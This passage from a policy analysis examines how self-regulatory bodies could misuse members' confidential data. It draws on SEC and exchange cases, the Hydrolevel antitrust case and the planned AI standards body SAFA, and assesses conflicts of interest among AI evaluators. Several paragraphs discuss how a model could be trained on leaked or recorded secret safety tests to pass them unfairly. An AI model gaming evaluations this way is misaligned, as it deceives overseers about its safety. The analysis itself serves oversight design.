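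To use most of these powers, the SEC must find that the SRO broke the securities laws, the SEC's rules or its own rules, or failed to enforce them against its members without a good excuse. This is a problem for firms worried about their data, because the ban that the SEC proposed in 2004 apparently never took effect, and an SRO that used a broker's file to set prices might not clearly have broken a rule. But the law requires every SRO to obey its own rules, so if an SRO's rulebook limits how it uses firms' data, the SEC can enforce that limit. The SEC can also add such a rule itself.

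The SEC has penalised exchanges several times for the way they ran their markets. In a 2016 court brief, the SEC listed three examples:

- In 2012 it penalised the NYSE for giving paying customers early market data, a practice that began in 2008.
- In 2014 it penalised the NYSE's exchanges for charging customers different rates between 2006 and 2010 for co-location, which lets traders put their computers next to an exchange's own. The exchanges had also not followed the required process for getting the service approved.
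- In 2015 it imposed a $14 million penalty on two Direct Edge exchanges. Some of their order types, the instructions that traders attach to orders, worked differently from the descriptions filed with the SEC, and the exchanges had told only certain high-frequency traders how they really worked.

The SEC can also act against failures of supervision, as it did against NASD in 1996. But the three later cases were easier to prove than misuse of regulatory data would be, because the SEC could check each exchange's conduct against a rule or a filing. If an exchange used surveillance records to design a rebate, the rebate could still match its filing exactly.

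The penalties also came four years or more after the practices began, which weakens them as a deterrent. The hypothetical exchange whose rebates earned about $2.5 million a year would make $12.6 million in five years. A $14 million penalty would outweigh this only if the chance of being caught were above 90%. If the chance were 10%, the penalty would have to be $126 million. (An exchange would also lose some of its customers' trust, so the real figure is probably lower.)

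### Where immunity from private lawsuits ends

Private lawsuits could add to the SEC's penalties, but US courts give SROs absolute immunity when they act as regulators, so an injured firm can't get damages even if the SRO treated it badly. The courts based this on the immunity of judges and prosecutors, who might otherwise let the fear of being sued influence their decisions. SRO immunity first appeared in a 1985 case about NASD's disciplinary proceedings, and later courts extended it to other supervisory work. An SRO that claims immunity has to show that it applies.

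Steven Weissman's lawsuit against NASD and Nasdaq tested whether immunity also covers an SRO's commercial activities. Weissman had bought 82,800 shares in the telecoms company WorldCom for his children and lost almost everything when it collapsed. He said he had relied on Nasdaq's advertisements, which presented WorldCom as a successful company, and that Nasdaq had not disclosed that it made money from trading in the shares. Nasdaq replied that it was immune for anything "consistent with" its powers as an SRO.

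The Eleventh Circuit rejected that test in *Weissman v. National Association of Securities Dealers, Inc* (2007). It held that an SRO is immune only when it does a regulator's work, and that these advertisements served Nasdaq's own business. It said judges should look at an act's function, not the SRO's motive. Four of the judges would have given Nasdaq immunity for one newspaper advertisement because they thought it told investors about Nasdaq's financial standards for listed companies. The line between regulation and business can therefore be hard to draw even when everyone can read the evidence.

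In *City of Providence*, investors sued several exchanges for selling fast data feeds, co-location and complex order types to high-frequency traders. A lower court had found the exchanges immune from suit over the feeds and order types but not over co-location. The Second Circuit held that they were not immune for any of the three, because an exchange acts as a regulated business, not a regulator, when it runs its own market. The court let the case continue but did not decide whether the investors' accusations were true.

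Neither ruling concerned commercial use of regulatory data, but their focus on function suggests how courts might treat it. An exchange is probably immune when it demands a broker's records, but probably not when its pricing team uses them to design a rebate, because setting prices is a business activity wherever the information came from. A broker should therefore base its lawsuit on the exchange's later use of the records.

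The same test protects some serious abuses. If an examiner orders a burdensome inspection of a broker because the broker competes with the exchange, the inspection is still regulatory, and the exchange keeps its immunity despite the bad motive. Leaks to favoured members may also be protected. In an earlier case that the Second Circuit describes, investors alleged that the NYSE had warned trading firms about coming investigations so that they could hide evidence. The court found the NYSE immune because the allegation concerned its supervision of those firms. An SRO might also be immune if it mentioned a member's file while discussing an investigation, but its claim would be weaker if it sold the file to a competitor.

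An exchange that loses immunity can still win the case. The SEC argued in its brief that courts should dismiss claims that conflict with its own regulation, such as a challenge to an exchange that followed rules the SEC had approved. An exchange might use this argument to defend a rebate it had filed. The broker could answer that its claim was about the secret use of its records, which the exchange never mentioned in the filing. The broker would also need a law that lets it sue. The investors in *City of Providence* could use the ban on securities fraud, but that ban might not help a broker who lost clients, because the broker would not necessarily have been deceived into buying or selling shares.

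### Hydrolevel and the boiler code

The clearest example of a competitor exploiting a private body's power comes from outside finance. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is a non-profit that publishes engineering codes and relies heavily on industry volunteers. Its codes are only advisory, but 46 US states had adopted its boiler code by the time of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982).

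The code required heating boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low, since a boiler without enough water can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the mid-1960s Hydrolevel began selling a version with a short time delay, so that bubbling water wouldn't switch off the boiler unnecessarily. Early in 1971 Hydrolevel won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

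John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and some colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for an insurance company. James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it.

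ASME's staff followed their usual procedure and passed the letter to Hardin. He treated his reply as "unofficial", which let him write it without consulting the rest of the subcommittee. He wrote that a time delay would leave no assurance that the water would stay at a safe level. This was misleading, because a manufacturer could place the device high enough to allow for the delay. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it and sent it on ASME's stationery. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's device broke the code.

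Hydrolevel heard about the letter months later from a former customer and asked ASME to correct it. By then James was chairman of the subcommittee. In June 1972 ASME replied that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it confirmed the intent of its earlier letter and added a warning that James had suggested. Hydrolevel's sales continued to suffer. After the *Wall Street Journal* wrote about the company in 1974, ASME investigated and concluded that its officials had all acted properly. It had not discovered that James helped write the original question, which came out only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 1975, almost four years after the letter.

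Hydrolevel sued, but had to sell everything except the lawsuit for salvage value before the trial. McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and Hardin's employer for $75,000. ASME went to trial and lost, and the court ordered it to pay more than $7 million. An appeals court ruled this was too much, and the case eventually settled for $4.75 million.

The U.S. Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law by six votes to three. Customers had trusted the letter because it appeared to come from ASME, so ASME was responsible for it even though Hardin and James were not trying to help the organisation. ASME had argued that it should be liable only if it had approved their conduct. The Court answered that such a rule would reward an organisation for staying ignorant of what its volunteers did.

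Justice Powell, dissenting, thought it unfair that a non-profit society that had gained nothing should face a far larger bill than the companies that benefited. He warned that ASME might stop answering questions about its codes to protect itself. ASME instead began publishing its answers, and the review before publication caught a few mistakes.

The Hydrolevel ruling may be less helpful to a firm whose file leaks, because Hydrolevel's competitor misused ASME's authority rather than confidential data. If an examiner uses his official position to demand a file that his employer wants, the firm hands it over because it trusts the body, much as customers trusted ASME's letter. But if he tells his employer what is in a file the body already holds, nobody outside the body has relied on his authority. The firm would have to find another ground on which a court might hold the body liable. ASME's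 solution of publication wouldn't work either, because the body is supposed to keep the files confidential.

### With and without a government supervisor

A private body that only has contracts and antitrust law above it is easier to sue than an SRO, but harder to inspect.

| | SRO supervised by the SEC | Body with no government supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Who can inspect it before anyone proves misuse | The SEC | Only someone whom its contracts allow in |
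| Who can change its rules | The SRO, usually with SEC approval; the SEC itself | The body or its members |
| Who can punish it | The SEC; private plaintiffs where immunity ends | Courts, after a lawsuit |
| Can a firm sue over an unfair inspection? | Probably not | Yes, if it breaks a contract or a law |

The last row follows from why SROs have immunity. They get it because they do work the government has delegated to them, so a body without delegated powers would presumably have none.

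Antitrust law gives plaintiffs a strong incentive to sue because it awards three times their losses. If the victim's loss equals the wrongdoer's gain, triple damages should deter misuse when the wrongdoer has more than a one-in-three chance of losing in court. That threshold is much lower than the 90% in the rebate example, but a firm that never learns what happened to its data won't sue. A firm that does sue would have to show harm to competition, not just that someone read a file without permission.

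Contracts can fill some of these gaps if firms negotiate them before handing over their data. The firms could choose the outside auditor and give the auditor the right to read the query log at any time. They could also require the body to explain a commercial decision if one of its staff had searched an affected firm's records shortly before. Since a firm may struggle to prove how much a leak cost it, the contract could set the damages in advance, although courts may refuse to enforce a sum far above any likely loss.

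The body also needs enough money or insurance to pay damages. The original judgment against ASME was more than half its annual budget of about $12 million, and a new organisation might have a much smaller budget. Each member should therefore sign the contract and accept liability for what its own employees do with the data while they serve on the body's committees.

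## Testing the AI standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would reportedly have no government supervisor. A rival developer that gave it confidential safety data would have to rely on the body's charter and a contract with the body to protect that data. Neither document is public yet, so a developer can only compare the reported plan with the safeguards used in finance and decide what to ask.

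### From Hassabis's proposal to SAFA

The plan began as a proposal for a supervised body. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), a white paper from June, described an industry-funded organisation that would set safety standards for frontier developers under an agency such as the Commerce Department. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published his own version and gave an interview about it for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). (He stopped running Google's AI work in August and now chairs Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).)

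In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis based the proposed body on FINRA. Developers would at first volunteer their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the US. The body would design its early tests with the developers and later write its own secret tests, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown in AI development. Hassabis wanted federal oversight and a board that included independent technical experts and people from open-source AI, though he expected the industry to provide most of the money.

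The White House was soon considering a similar body under the SEC, according to a Bloomberg News report relayed by Fortune (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal, but a draft executive order stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the order lacked support inside the administration. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. 李 adds that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved. Both explanations could be true, and both writers were summarising the same story.

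That story, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, appeared on 24 September. Its unnamed sources said the body would have no government oversight and that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

The companies have confirmed much less than has been reported. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body based on Hassabis's proposal, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Information about SAFA's name, launch date, functions, possible leaders and the decision to go ahead without the government all comes from unnamed sources.

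As of early December 2026, SAFA does not appear to have launched, published a charter or appointed a chief executive. On 2 December Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, still listed a FINRA for AI among the ideas under discussion. They would prefer a new government agency.

### What data SAFA might need

According to 李, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify auditors. It would also specify how developers should carry out their existing safety commitments and set the thresholds for deciding which models need assessment. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some members of the group doubt it has enough resources.

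Nobody has announced what data SAFA would ask for. The last two columns below are inferences from its reported functions.

| Reported function | Confidential safety data it could need | What a competitor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting tests before release | Model access, test results, safeguard designs | When a rival will launch, and which attacks get past its safeguards |
| Writing rules for incident reports | Incident records, if SAFA also receives the reports | Which of a rival's controls failed |
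| Spelling out safety commitments | Monitoring logs, internal risk thresholds | Where a rival is cutting corners |
| Certifying auditors | Samples of an auditor's past work | Findings about the developers it audited |
| Deciding which models need assessment | Capability scores for unreleased models | How far a rival has got |
| Testing models itself (undecided) | Direct access to unreleased models | Most of the above |

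SAFA's reported functions do not include having developers examine one another's systems. But if SAFA borrowed its testers from the founding companies, the risk to confidentiality would be much the same.

SAFA could do several of these jobs with very little data. For example, it could write the rules for incident reports and have developers send the reports to CAISI. It could certify auditors by setting an exam, without reading their past work. But if it tested models itself, it could have access to unreleased models from several competitors at once.

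Even the date of a test is useful to a competitor. Suppose a developer submits a model on 1 June for release on 1 July. A founding company that learns of the submission on 3 June has four weeks to bring forward its own launch, cut its prices or sign up the customers most likely to switch.

### Limits on use

Nobody has announced a limit on what SAFA or its founders could do with another developer's data. Google comes closest in its white paper, where it recommends that auditors submit their final reports to the supervised body in confidence, to protect intellectual property and prevent misuse of security findings. This would keep the reports from the public, but Google also wants industry representatives on the body's board, and they might read a rival's report.

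A developer outside the founding group should therefore ask for a clause that limits the use of its data to supervision. The clause should specify whether anyone may use the data to train or test another company's models. Suppose a developer gives SAFA a record of 10,000 attempts to get past its safeguards. A founder could use the record to train its own model to resist the same attacks. This would serve SAFA's purpose by making the founder's model safer, but the founder would also benefit from a competitor's research without paying for it. If this happened often, developers would have less reason to do such research or to report it.

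The clause also needs an exception for warnings. If a tester finds an attack that works on every developer's model, keeping it confidential would leave the other developers exposed. SAFA could give the developer whose model was tested a few days to fix the problem, then warn all the others at the same time without naming that developer.

Publishing only totals would give little protection, because SAFA would have few members and the founders would have many chances to pool their own figures. If SAFA reported 50 serious incidents at four developers, and the three founders had 36 between them, they could work out that the fourth had 14.

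If the body coordinated a slowdown, as Hassabis suggests, it would need even more sensitive information. To check that a developer had slowed down, it might have to know when the developer planned to train its next model and with how much computing power. A competitor with this schedule could plan its own products around it. An outside developer should ask whether the founders would see the schedule or only learn whether each company had complied.

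### Separation from the founders

Reports on SAFA name possible leaders but do not explain how its board would work. Candidates for chief executive reportedly include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump White House, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. The companies had already approached both, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. 李 cautions that the group had not formally approached everyone on its list.

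Even if SAFA sold nothing, its founders' control would create a conflict of interest. A chief executive from outside the three companies would help, but not much if the founders could dismiss that person, cut the budget or supply most of the staff. A developer should ask who appoints most of the board, whether directors from the founding companies can see files about named competitors, and what would happen if a founder providing, for example, 30% of the budget stopped paying.

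Borrowed staff could also give the founders an unfair advantage in the tests. Suppose SAFA has a secret test of 500 dangerous requests, and a model passes if it refuses at least 95% of them. A researcher on loan from a founder wrote 100 of the requests, and the founder's model has learned to refuse all of those. It also refuses 376 of the other 400 (94%), so it passes with 476 out of 500 (95.2%). A competitor's model that refuses 94% of all 500 fails, although it is just as safe on requests it has not seen.

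An outside developer should ask who writes the tests as well as who sees the results. SAFA could let researchers on loan advise on what to test but have its permanent staff write the requests. It would also need cooling-off periods for those staff, because the founding companies are among the most likely to hire them next.

### Who could see the data

No access rules for SAFA are public. Google proposes that auditors see only standard, predefined sets of documents, such as model cards, which are developers' technical summaries of their models. This would reduce the risk of a leak, but an auditor would need the original test records to find out that a developer had left a result it disliked out of a model card. Google is one of the companies that would face these audits, so it has a reason to prefer limited ones.

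Objections to sharing data are hard to judge because a developer that refuses to hand over its test records may be worried about competitors or about what the auditor would find. SAFA could distinguish between the two by offering to inspect the records on the developer's premises, with nobody from a competitor present. A developer that still refused would have to give a reason other than confidentiality.

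Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, warn that a body with early access to every frontier developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for foreign espionage. They suggest sorting its findings from the start into public ratings, findings confidential to the developer, and classified details about dangerous capabilities. These tiers would also help keep a developer's data from rivals, provided that the founders' staff had no right to see the second tier.

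The location of the tests also matters. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can record the secret questions and train its next model on them. If SAFA gets a copy of the model, the developer has to trust SAFA's security. A computing facility that neither side controls could solve both problems, but it would be another target for spies. An outside developer should ask which arrangement SAFA would use, who could copy the model, and when SAFA would delete it.

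### Who could hold SAFA to account

SAFA's enforcement powers are still undefined, according to Stan. The founders also haven't said who could inspect SAFA. Because SAFA has no government supervisor to inspect it, a developer should ask for an outside auditor whom the founders can't dismiss, and should ask each founder to accept liability for its own staff.

The developer should also ask what happens if it says no, because the rules on membership are unsettled. Even if SAFA called itself voluntary, a developer that stayed out could lose sales if large customers bought only models that met its standards. In Hassabis's plan, a voluntary review would later become a condition of selling in the US. If SAFA followed the same path, files that a developer gave it voluntarily might end up with a compulsory regulator. The contract should say whether the developer could take them back before that happened.

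Lawsuits could also expose the data. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* reports that one lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of breaching antitrust law by agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. If SAFA held records of developers' plans, plaintiffs in such a case might try to obtain them. SAFA should at least have to tell a developer about such a demand before complying, so the developer could ask the court to keep its records secret.

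### Other designs for the body

Thomas supports industry regulation, but under a new government agency with the final say over rules and penalties. He argues that competition discourages safety, because a developer that spends longer on testing releases its models later and may lose customers and investors. Compulsory membership, he says, would solve this problem by holding all developers to the same standard. He wants developers to help write the rules because they know details that outsiders don't, and because legislation can't keep up with the technology.

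SAFA would keep the industry's expertise but lack the new agency in Thomas's design and, as far as anyone has reported, compulsory membership. A developer that distrusted the founders could protect its data by staying out, but it would also escape the rules. Thomas's design would prevent this by making membership compulsory, but that would make the data problem worse, since every developer would have to share its data with a body run partly by its competitors. His case therefore depends heavily on whether the new agency would enforce limits on access to that data.

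Nguyen and colleagues would divide the work among separate organisations. Funders outside the industry would pay for the standards, and the developers would pay for shared testing tools. The evaluations would go to institutions with a record of serving the public, such as the research organisation RAND working with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-rights group. The developers would together commit money and model access for several years, so that none could quietly withdraw one or the other.

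They argue mainly about lenient rules, comparing developers that fund their own evaluators to the companies that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their debt before the 2008 financial crisis. The design would also protect data, because the people who write standards would not need to see a rival's files, and the evaluators would have no AI products to sell. However, the source of the neutral funding is unspecified, and no institution has yet evaluated frontier models at scale, as they acknowledge. RAND would need to hire experts, many of whom now work for the developers.

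The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, published a more sceptical view. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulation but rejects it as a substitute for public oversight. He worries about a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. His argument is mainly about who makes the rules, and it would still apply if SAFA never leaked confidential data.

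### The objections of Cohere and Meta

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but, as quoted in The Straits Times, questioned who writes them, who gets to take part and whose interests they protect. Cohere has since accepted some independent testing of its models by signing an international declaration in November, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. This suggests that Cohere objects more to the founders' control of the standards body than to testing.

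Cohere fears rules that are too strict for outsiders, whereas critics of self-regulation usually fear rules that are too lenient for members. SAFA could have both faults if its founders set a standard that they already meet but that a smaller company would find expensive. Thomas thinks this risk is small because compliance would add little to the billions of dollars that training a frontier model already costs. That is reasonable for the largest developers, but less so for a company with a much smaller budget whose model only just crosses SAFA's threshold.

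Meta objects to coordination itself. Zuckerberg believes each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat. The voluntary White House accord of 29 September, which Meta signed, also makes each company responsible for its own technology. This approach would keep Meta's data away from its rivals, but outsiders would have to rely on Meta's own claims that its models were safe. 李 reports that SAFA's first round of assessments would probably not include Meta and many open-source developers, though they could be covered later if their models became capable enough.

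In these reports, neither company claims that the founders would exploit confidential data. SAFA could give Cohere a board seat and a vote on the rules, which is the obvious answer to its complaint, but if board members could read confidential files, one more competitor would see everyone else's. SAFA should therefore let all its members vote on the standards but let none of them, including the founders, see another developer's files.

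## Establishing whether an AI evaluator is tied to a developer

Barring SAFA's members from one another's files would achieve little if a member could see the files through an outside evaluator that it owned or paid. A developer therefore needs to know who owns and pays an evaluator before giving it confidential safety data.

An evaluator is developer-affiliated if a frontier developer owns, funds, partners with or staffs it, or if it is a team inside a developer. This covers anything from a subsidiary to a university group with some free computing, so the label alone is little help in judging the danger. A tie can lead an evaluator to report its findings less honestly, expose a competitor's data, or do both.

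An evaluator's conflict of interest depends on whose model it is testing. Suppose developer A owns part of an evaluator. When the evaluator tests A's model, it has a reason to be lenient, but A learns no competitor's secrets. When it tests a competitor's model, it has a reason to be harsh, and A might learn what the evaluator finds.

### Checking for six kinds of tie

| Tie to a developer | Threat to honest findings | Threat to a rival's data |
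|---|---|---|
| Ownership | High, because the owner gains when its own models do well and its rivals' do badly | High if the owner can appoint managers or demand information |
| Commercial partnership | High if criticism of the partner would cost the evaluator sales | High if the same staff evaluate models and work with the partner |
| Funding or free computing | Moderate to high, depending on how easily the evaluator could replace it | Low, unless the funder gets data or early reports in return |
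| Staff equity | Depends on how much of a person's wealth is at stake | Moderate, because a tip-off could raise the value of the shares |
| Past or expected employment | Moderate, from loyalty or the hope of a job | High, because people remember what they have read |
| Board seats | High if directors can influence budgets or publication | High if directors see files about named companies |

A developer or standards body could check an evaluator as follows:

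1. Identify the company that would sign the contract, its ultimate owner and any subcontractors.
2. Ask about all six ties to every frontier developer, not just the one whose model is under test.
3. Get a size and a date for each tie, such as the percentage owned, the share of revenue or the day a job ended.
4. Put the same questions to each person who would see the data.
5. Decide separately whether the evaluator can judge the model fairly and whether it can safely hold the data.
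6. Require the evaluator to report any change, and repeat the check when it does.

The fifth step matters because the two answers can differ. For example, a researcher who left a competitor last month might judge a model fairly but still be the wrong person to read its developer's list of unfixed weaknesses.

A developer's share of an evaluator's total revenue can understate how much the evaluator depends on that developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of frontier developers, reports that other fields usually consider a client large enough to threaten an auditor's independence when it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. Suppose a consulting group with annual revenue of $60 billion earns $200 million of it, or about 0.3%, from one developer. If all the work goes to a specialist unit with revenue of $250 million,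 the developer provides 80% of the unit's income, and the unit's managers will be anxious to keep it. The evaluator should therefore report the developer's share of both the group's revenue and the unit's.

An evaluator that works only for frontier developers would struggle to meet the benchmark. Even if six developers paid it equally, each would provide almost 17% of its revenue. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold for this reason.

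A developer can also withdraw access to its models, so an evaluator on a fixed fee, or with no fee, may still worry that it won't be invited back after a harsh report. This worry is hard to record in a register because it doesn't involve a payment, but the evaluator can at least disclose how much of its work needs the developer's permission.

### Scale AI and Meta

Scale AI sold training data to developers and also ranked their models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) reproduces a page that showed OpenAI and Cohere as Scale's customers while Scale was evaluating their models. Scale kept its test questions private so that developers couldn't train on them, but this also prevented outsiders from checking whether the questions suited its customers.

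Bansal and Maini also simulated a subtler problem, in which the people who write a customer's training data later judge its model. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood in for the experts at two rival data companies. Each answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a third model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then compared the two copies' replies to 805 new questions. GPT-4o chose the copy trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, and Claude chose the copy trained on its own answers 60.9% of the time.

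The results show that the choice of judge matters, but not that both judges were biased. Claude may have favoured its own style, or the copy trained on Claude's answers may really have been better and GPT-4o too generous to the other copy. The researchers report a separate bias score for each judge, but both scores come from the same gap of 93 answers between the judges. They saw no sign of this effect in Scale's actual rankings.

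In 2025 Meta bought a large stake in Scale. Scale already had a conflict of interest as a supplier to Meta's competitors, and the purchase added a control conflict. A company that supplies training data can learn what its customers are trying to improve. If a developer orders 20,000 worked examples of contract review in March, a competitor that knew about the order could guess what the developer plans to sell to lawyers in the autumn. Scale had always had a commercial reason to keep such orders secret, but now one of its owners could profit from knowing about them.

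The purchase does not show that Meta saw any customer's data. A shareholder's access depends on whether it has a seat on the board, what information it can demand and whether staff move between the two companies. These terms can matter more than the size of the stake. An owner of 10% with a director who reviews client projects may learn more than an owner of 40% with no such director. Clients therefore have little reason to rely on an evaluator's promise of independence until they have seen the terms.

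A client that distrusts an evaluator's new owner can leave, but the evaluator still holds the work it has done for that client. The contract should require the evaluator to warn its clients before a competitor buys a stake, and to delete their data on request before the sale closes.

### Anthropic and Accenture

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would evaluate its models from inside the company, with access comparable to an employee's. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. It will test the models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

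*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) describes the deal as spinning out a full-service evaluation practice, but Anthropic's announcement mentions no new or jointly owned company. Accenture owns Faculty, so it presumably decides the evaluators' pay and promotion.

The commercial ties are more worrying than the ownership. In December 2025, Accenture agreed to train 30,000 consultants to promote Anthropic's model, Claude, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Anthropic said the two companies would also jointly invest in a centre inside Accenture to design new AI products. The deal made Accenture one of Anthropic's three largest business customers, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team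 to Help Businesses Deploy AI*.

As a large customer, Accenture has some reason to want a frank assessment of Claude, because it will have to deal with the consequences if Claude fails in its clients' systems. But Accenture also earns money by installing Claude, and a damning report could cost it sales. Anthropic is also paying for the evaluation directly, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

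ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will also evaluate other developers. Accenture already had a commercial partnership with OpenAI similar to the one with Anthropic. Ties to both companies may make it less likely to favour either, but they don't protect anyone's data. Suppose Faculty's evaluators learn that another developer's next model makes mistakes in accounting. If they mention this to colleagues advising a bank on which model to buy, those colleagues could steer the bank towards Claude, and Anthropic would gain a customer without seeing the other developer's files.

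Anthropic said in September that many details were still undecided, and it has announced no barrier between Faculty and the consultants who sell Claude. Another developer should ask for one before it gives Faculty access to its files. Faculty's evaluators should have managers and bonuses that don't depend on sales of Claude, and they should wait a set time after reading a competitor's files before moving to Claude projects.

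### An evaluator with fewer commercial ties

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit, works inside Anthropic. It says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's statement does not fully answer them, since it doesn't mention donations from investors or personal ties. The critics' complaint alone, however, is not evidence that those ties affect METR's findings.

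An evaluator with no ties to a developer can still put a rival's data at risk. METR examined Anthropic's internal systems in March 2026 and OpenAI's that summer (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). Its staff could unintentionally carry ideas from one to the other. Brundage and colleagues raise the same concern about auditors who work for several AI companies. A developer therefore needs access limits and cooling-off periods even with an evaluator that passes every check for ties.

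The contract also determines whether an evaluator can publish its findings. In October, six METR employees had roughly the same access to Anthropic's systems as the company's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit with less access, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. An honest evaluator in that position could still be unable to report unfavorable findings, so the check should record who controls publication.

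### Independent of whom?

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1. Brundage and colleagues say it bars payment that depends on results and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. A tie to a competitor could count as such a conflict, but disclosing it would not stop information from reaching the competitor.

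Brundage and colleagues propose stricter rules, under which lead auditors would hold no direct equity in the company they audit and everyone else on the audit would disclose any they held. Audit firms would keep auditing separate from consulting and avoid depending heavily on any one client. But a lead auditor with $2 million of Anthropic shares could lead an audit of OpenAI, and read its incident records, without breaking the equity rule. Brundage and colleagues also suggest public registers of affiliations and shareholdings, which would at least let OpenAI find out about the auditor's shares.

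More than 100 AI researchers proposed a broader standard in a public letter on 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture. They said evaluators inside AI companies should not be "owned or governed by frontier AI companies" or do other significant business with them. This covers competitors as well as the company under test. Accenture appears to fail this standard because of its partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI. Someone who holds shares in a competitor might still pass, because the minimum conditions quoted by The Straits Times don't mention staff equity.

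Laws and official codes are vaguer still about competitors.

| Rule | What it asks of evaluators or developers | Does it cover ties to a competitor? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Evaluators that want a state designation must demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods | Depends on how the state interprets "independence" |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 | Registration alone excludes nobody |
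| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers must hire a third party for an independent audit every year from 2028 | The audit requirement does not say whom the auditor must be independent of |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models | The requirement leaves "independent" open |

Accounts differ on whether California passed SB 813 and on what it contains. Kalkar and colleagues list it as a law passed in September 2026, under which a state agency approves evaluators and no developer has to use one. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that the bill failed, and says it would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met a private organisation's standards. The legislature may have dropped the protection from lawsuits and passed the rest.

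An Ohio bill from December 2025 comes closer to covering competitors. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it would offer a voluntary licence to evaluators that can show independence from the AI industry. Read literally, that would rule out an evaluator with close ties to any developer, though regulators would still have to decide whether owning a few shares in a developer or having once worked for one compromised independence.

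A drafter could define an independent evaluator as one with none of the six ties to any frontier developer, then list exceptions, which might include a job that ended more than two years ago or shares held through an index fund. An evaluator who relied on an exception would have to disclose it to the company whose data they wanted, and the company could refuse to share the data with them.

### The White House deadline

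The White House accord has made these definitions more urgent. Officials met the signatories on 3 December 2026, and the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety, according to CNA (2026). They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

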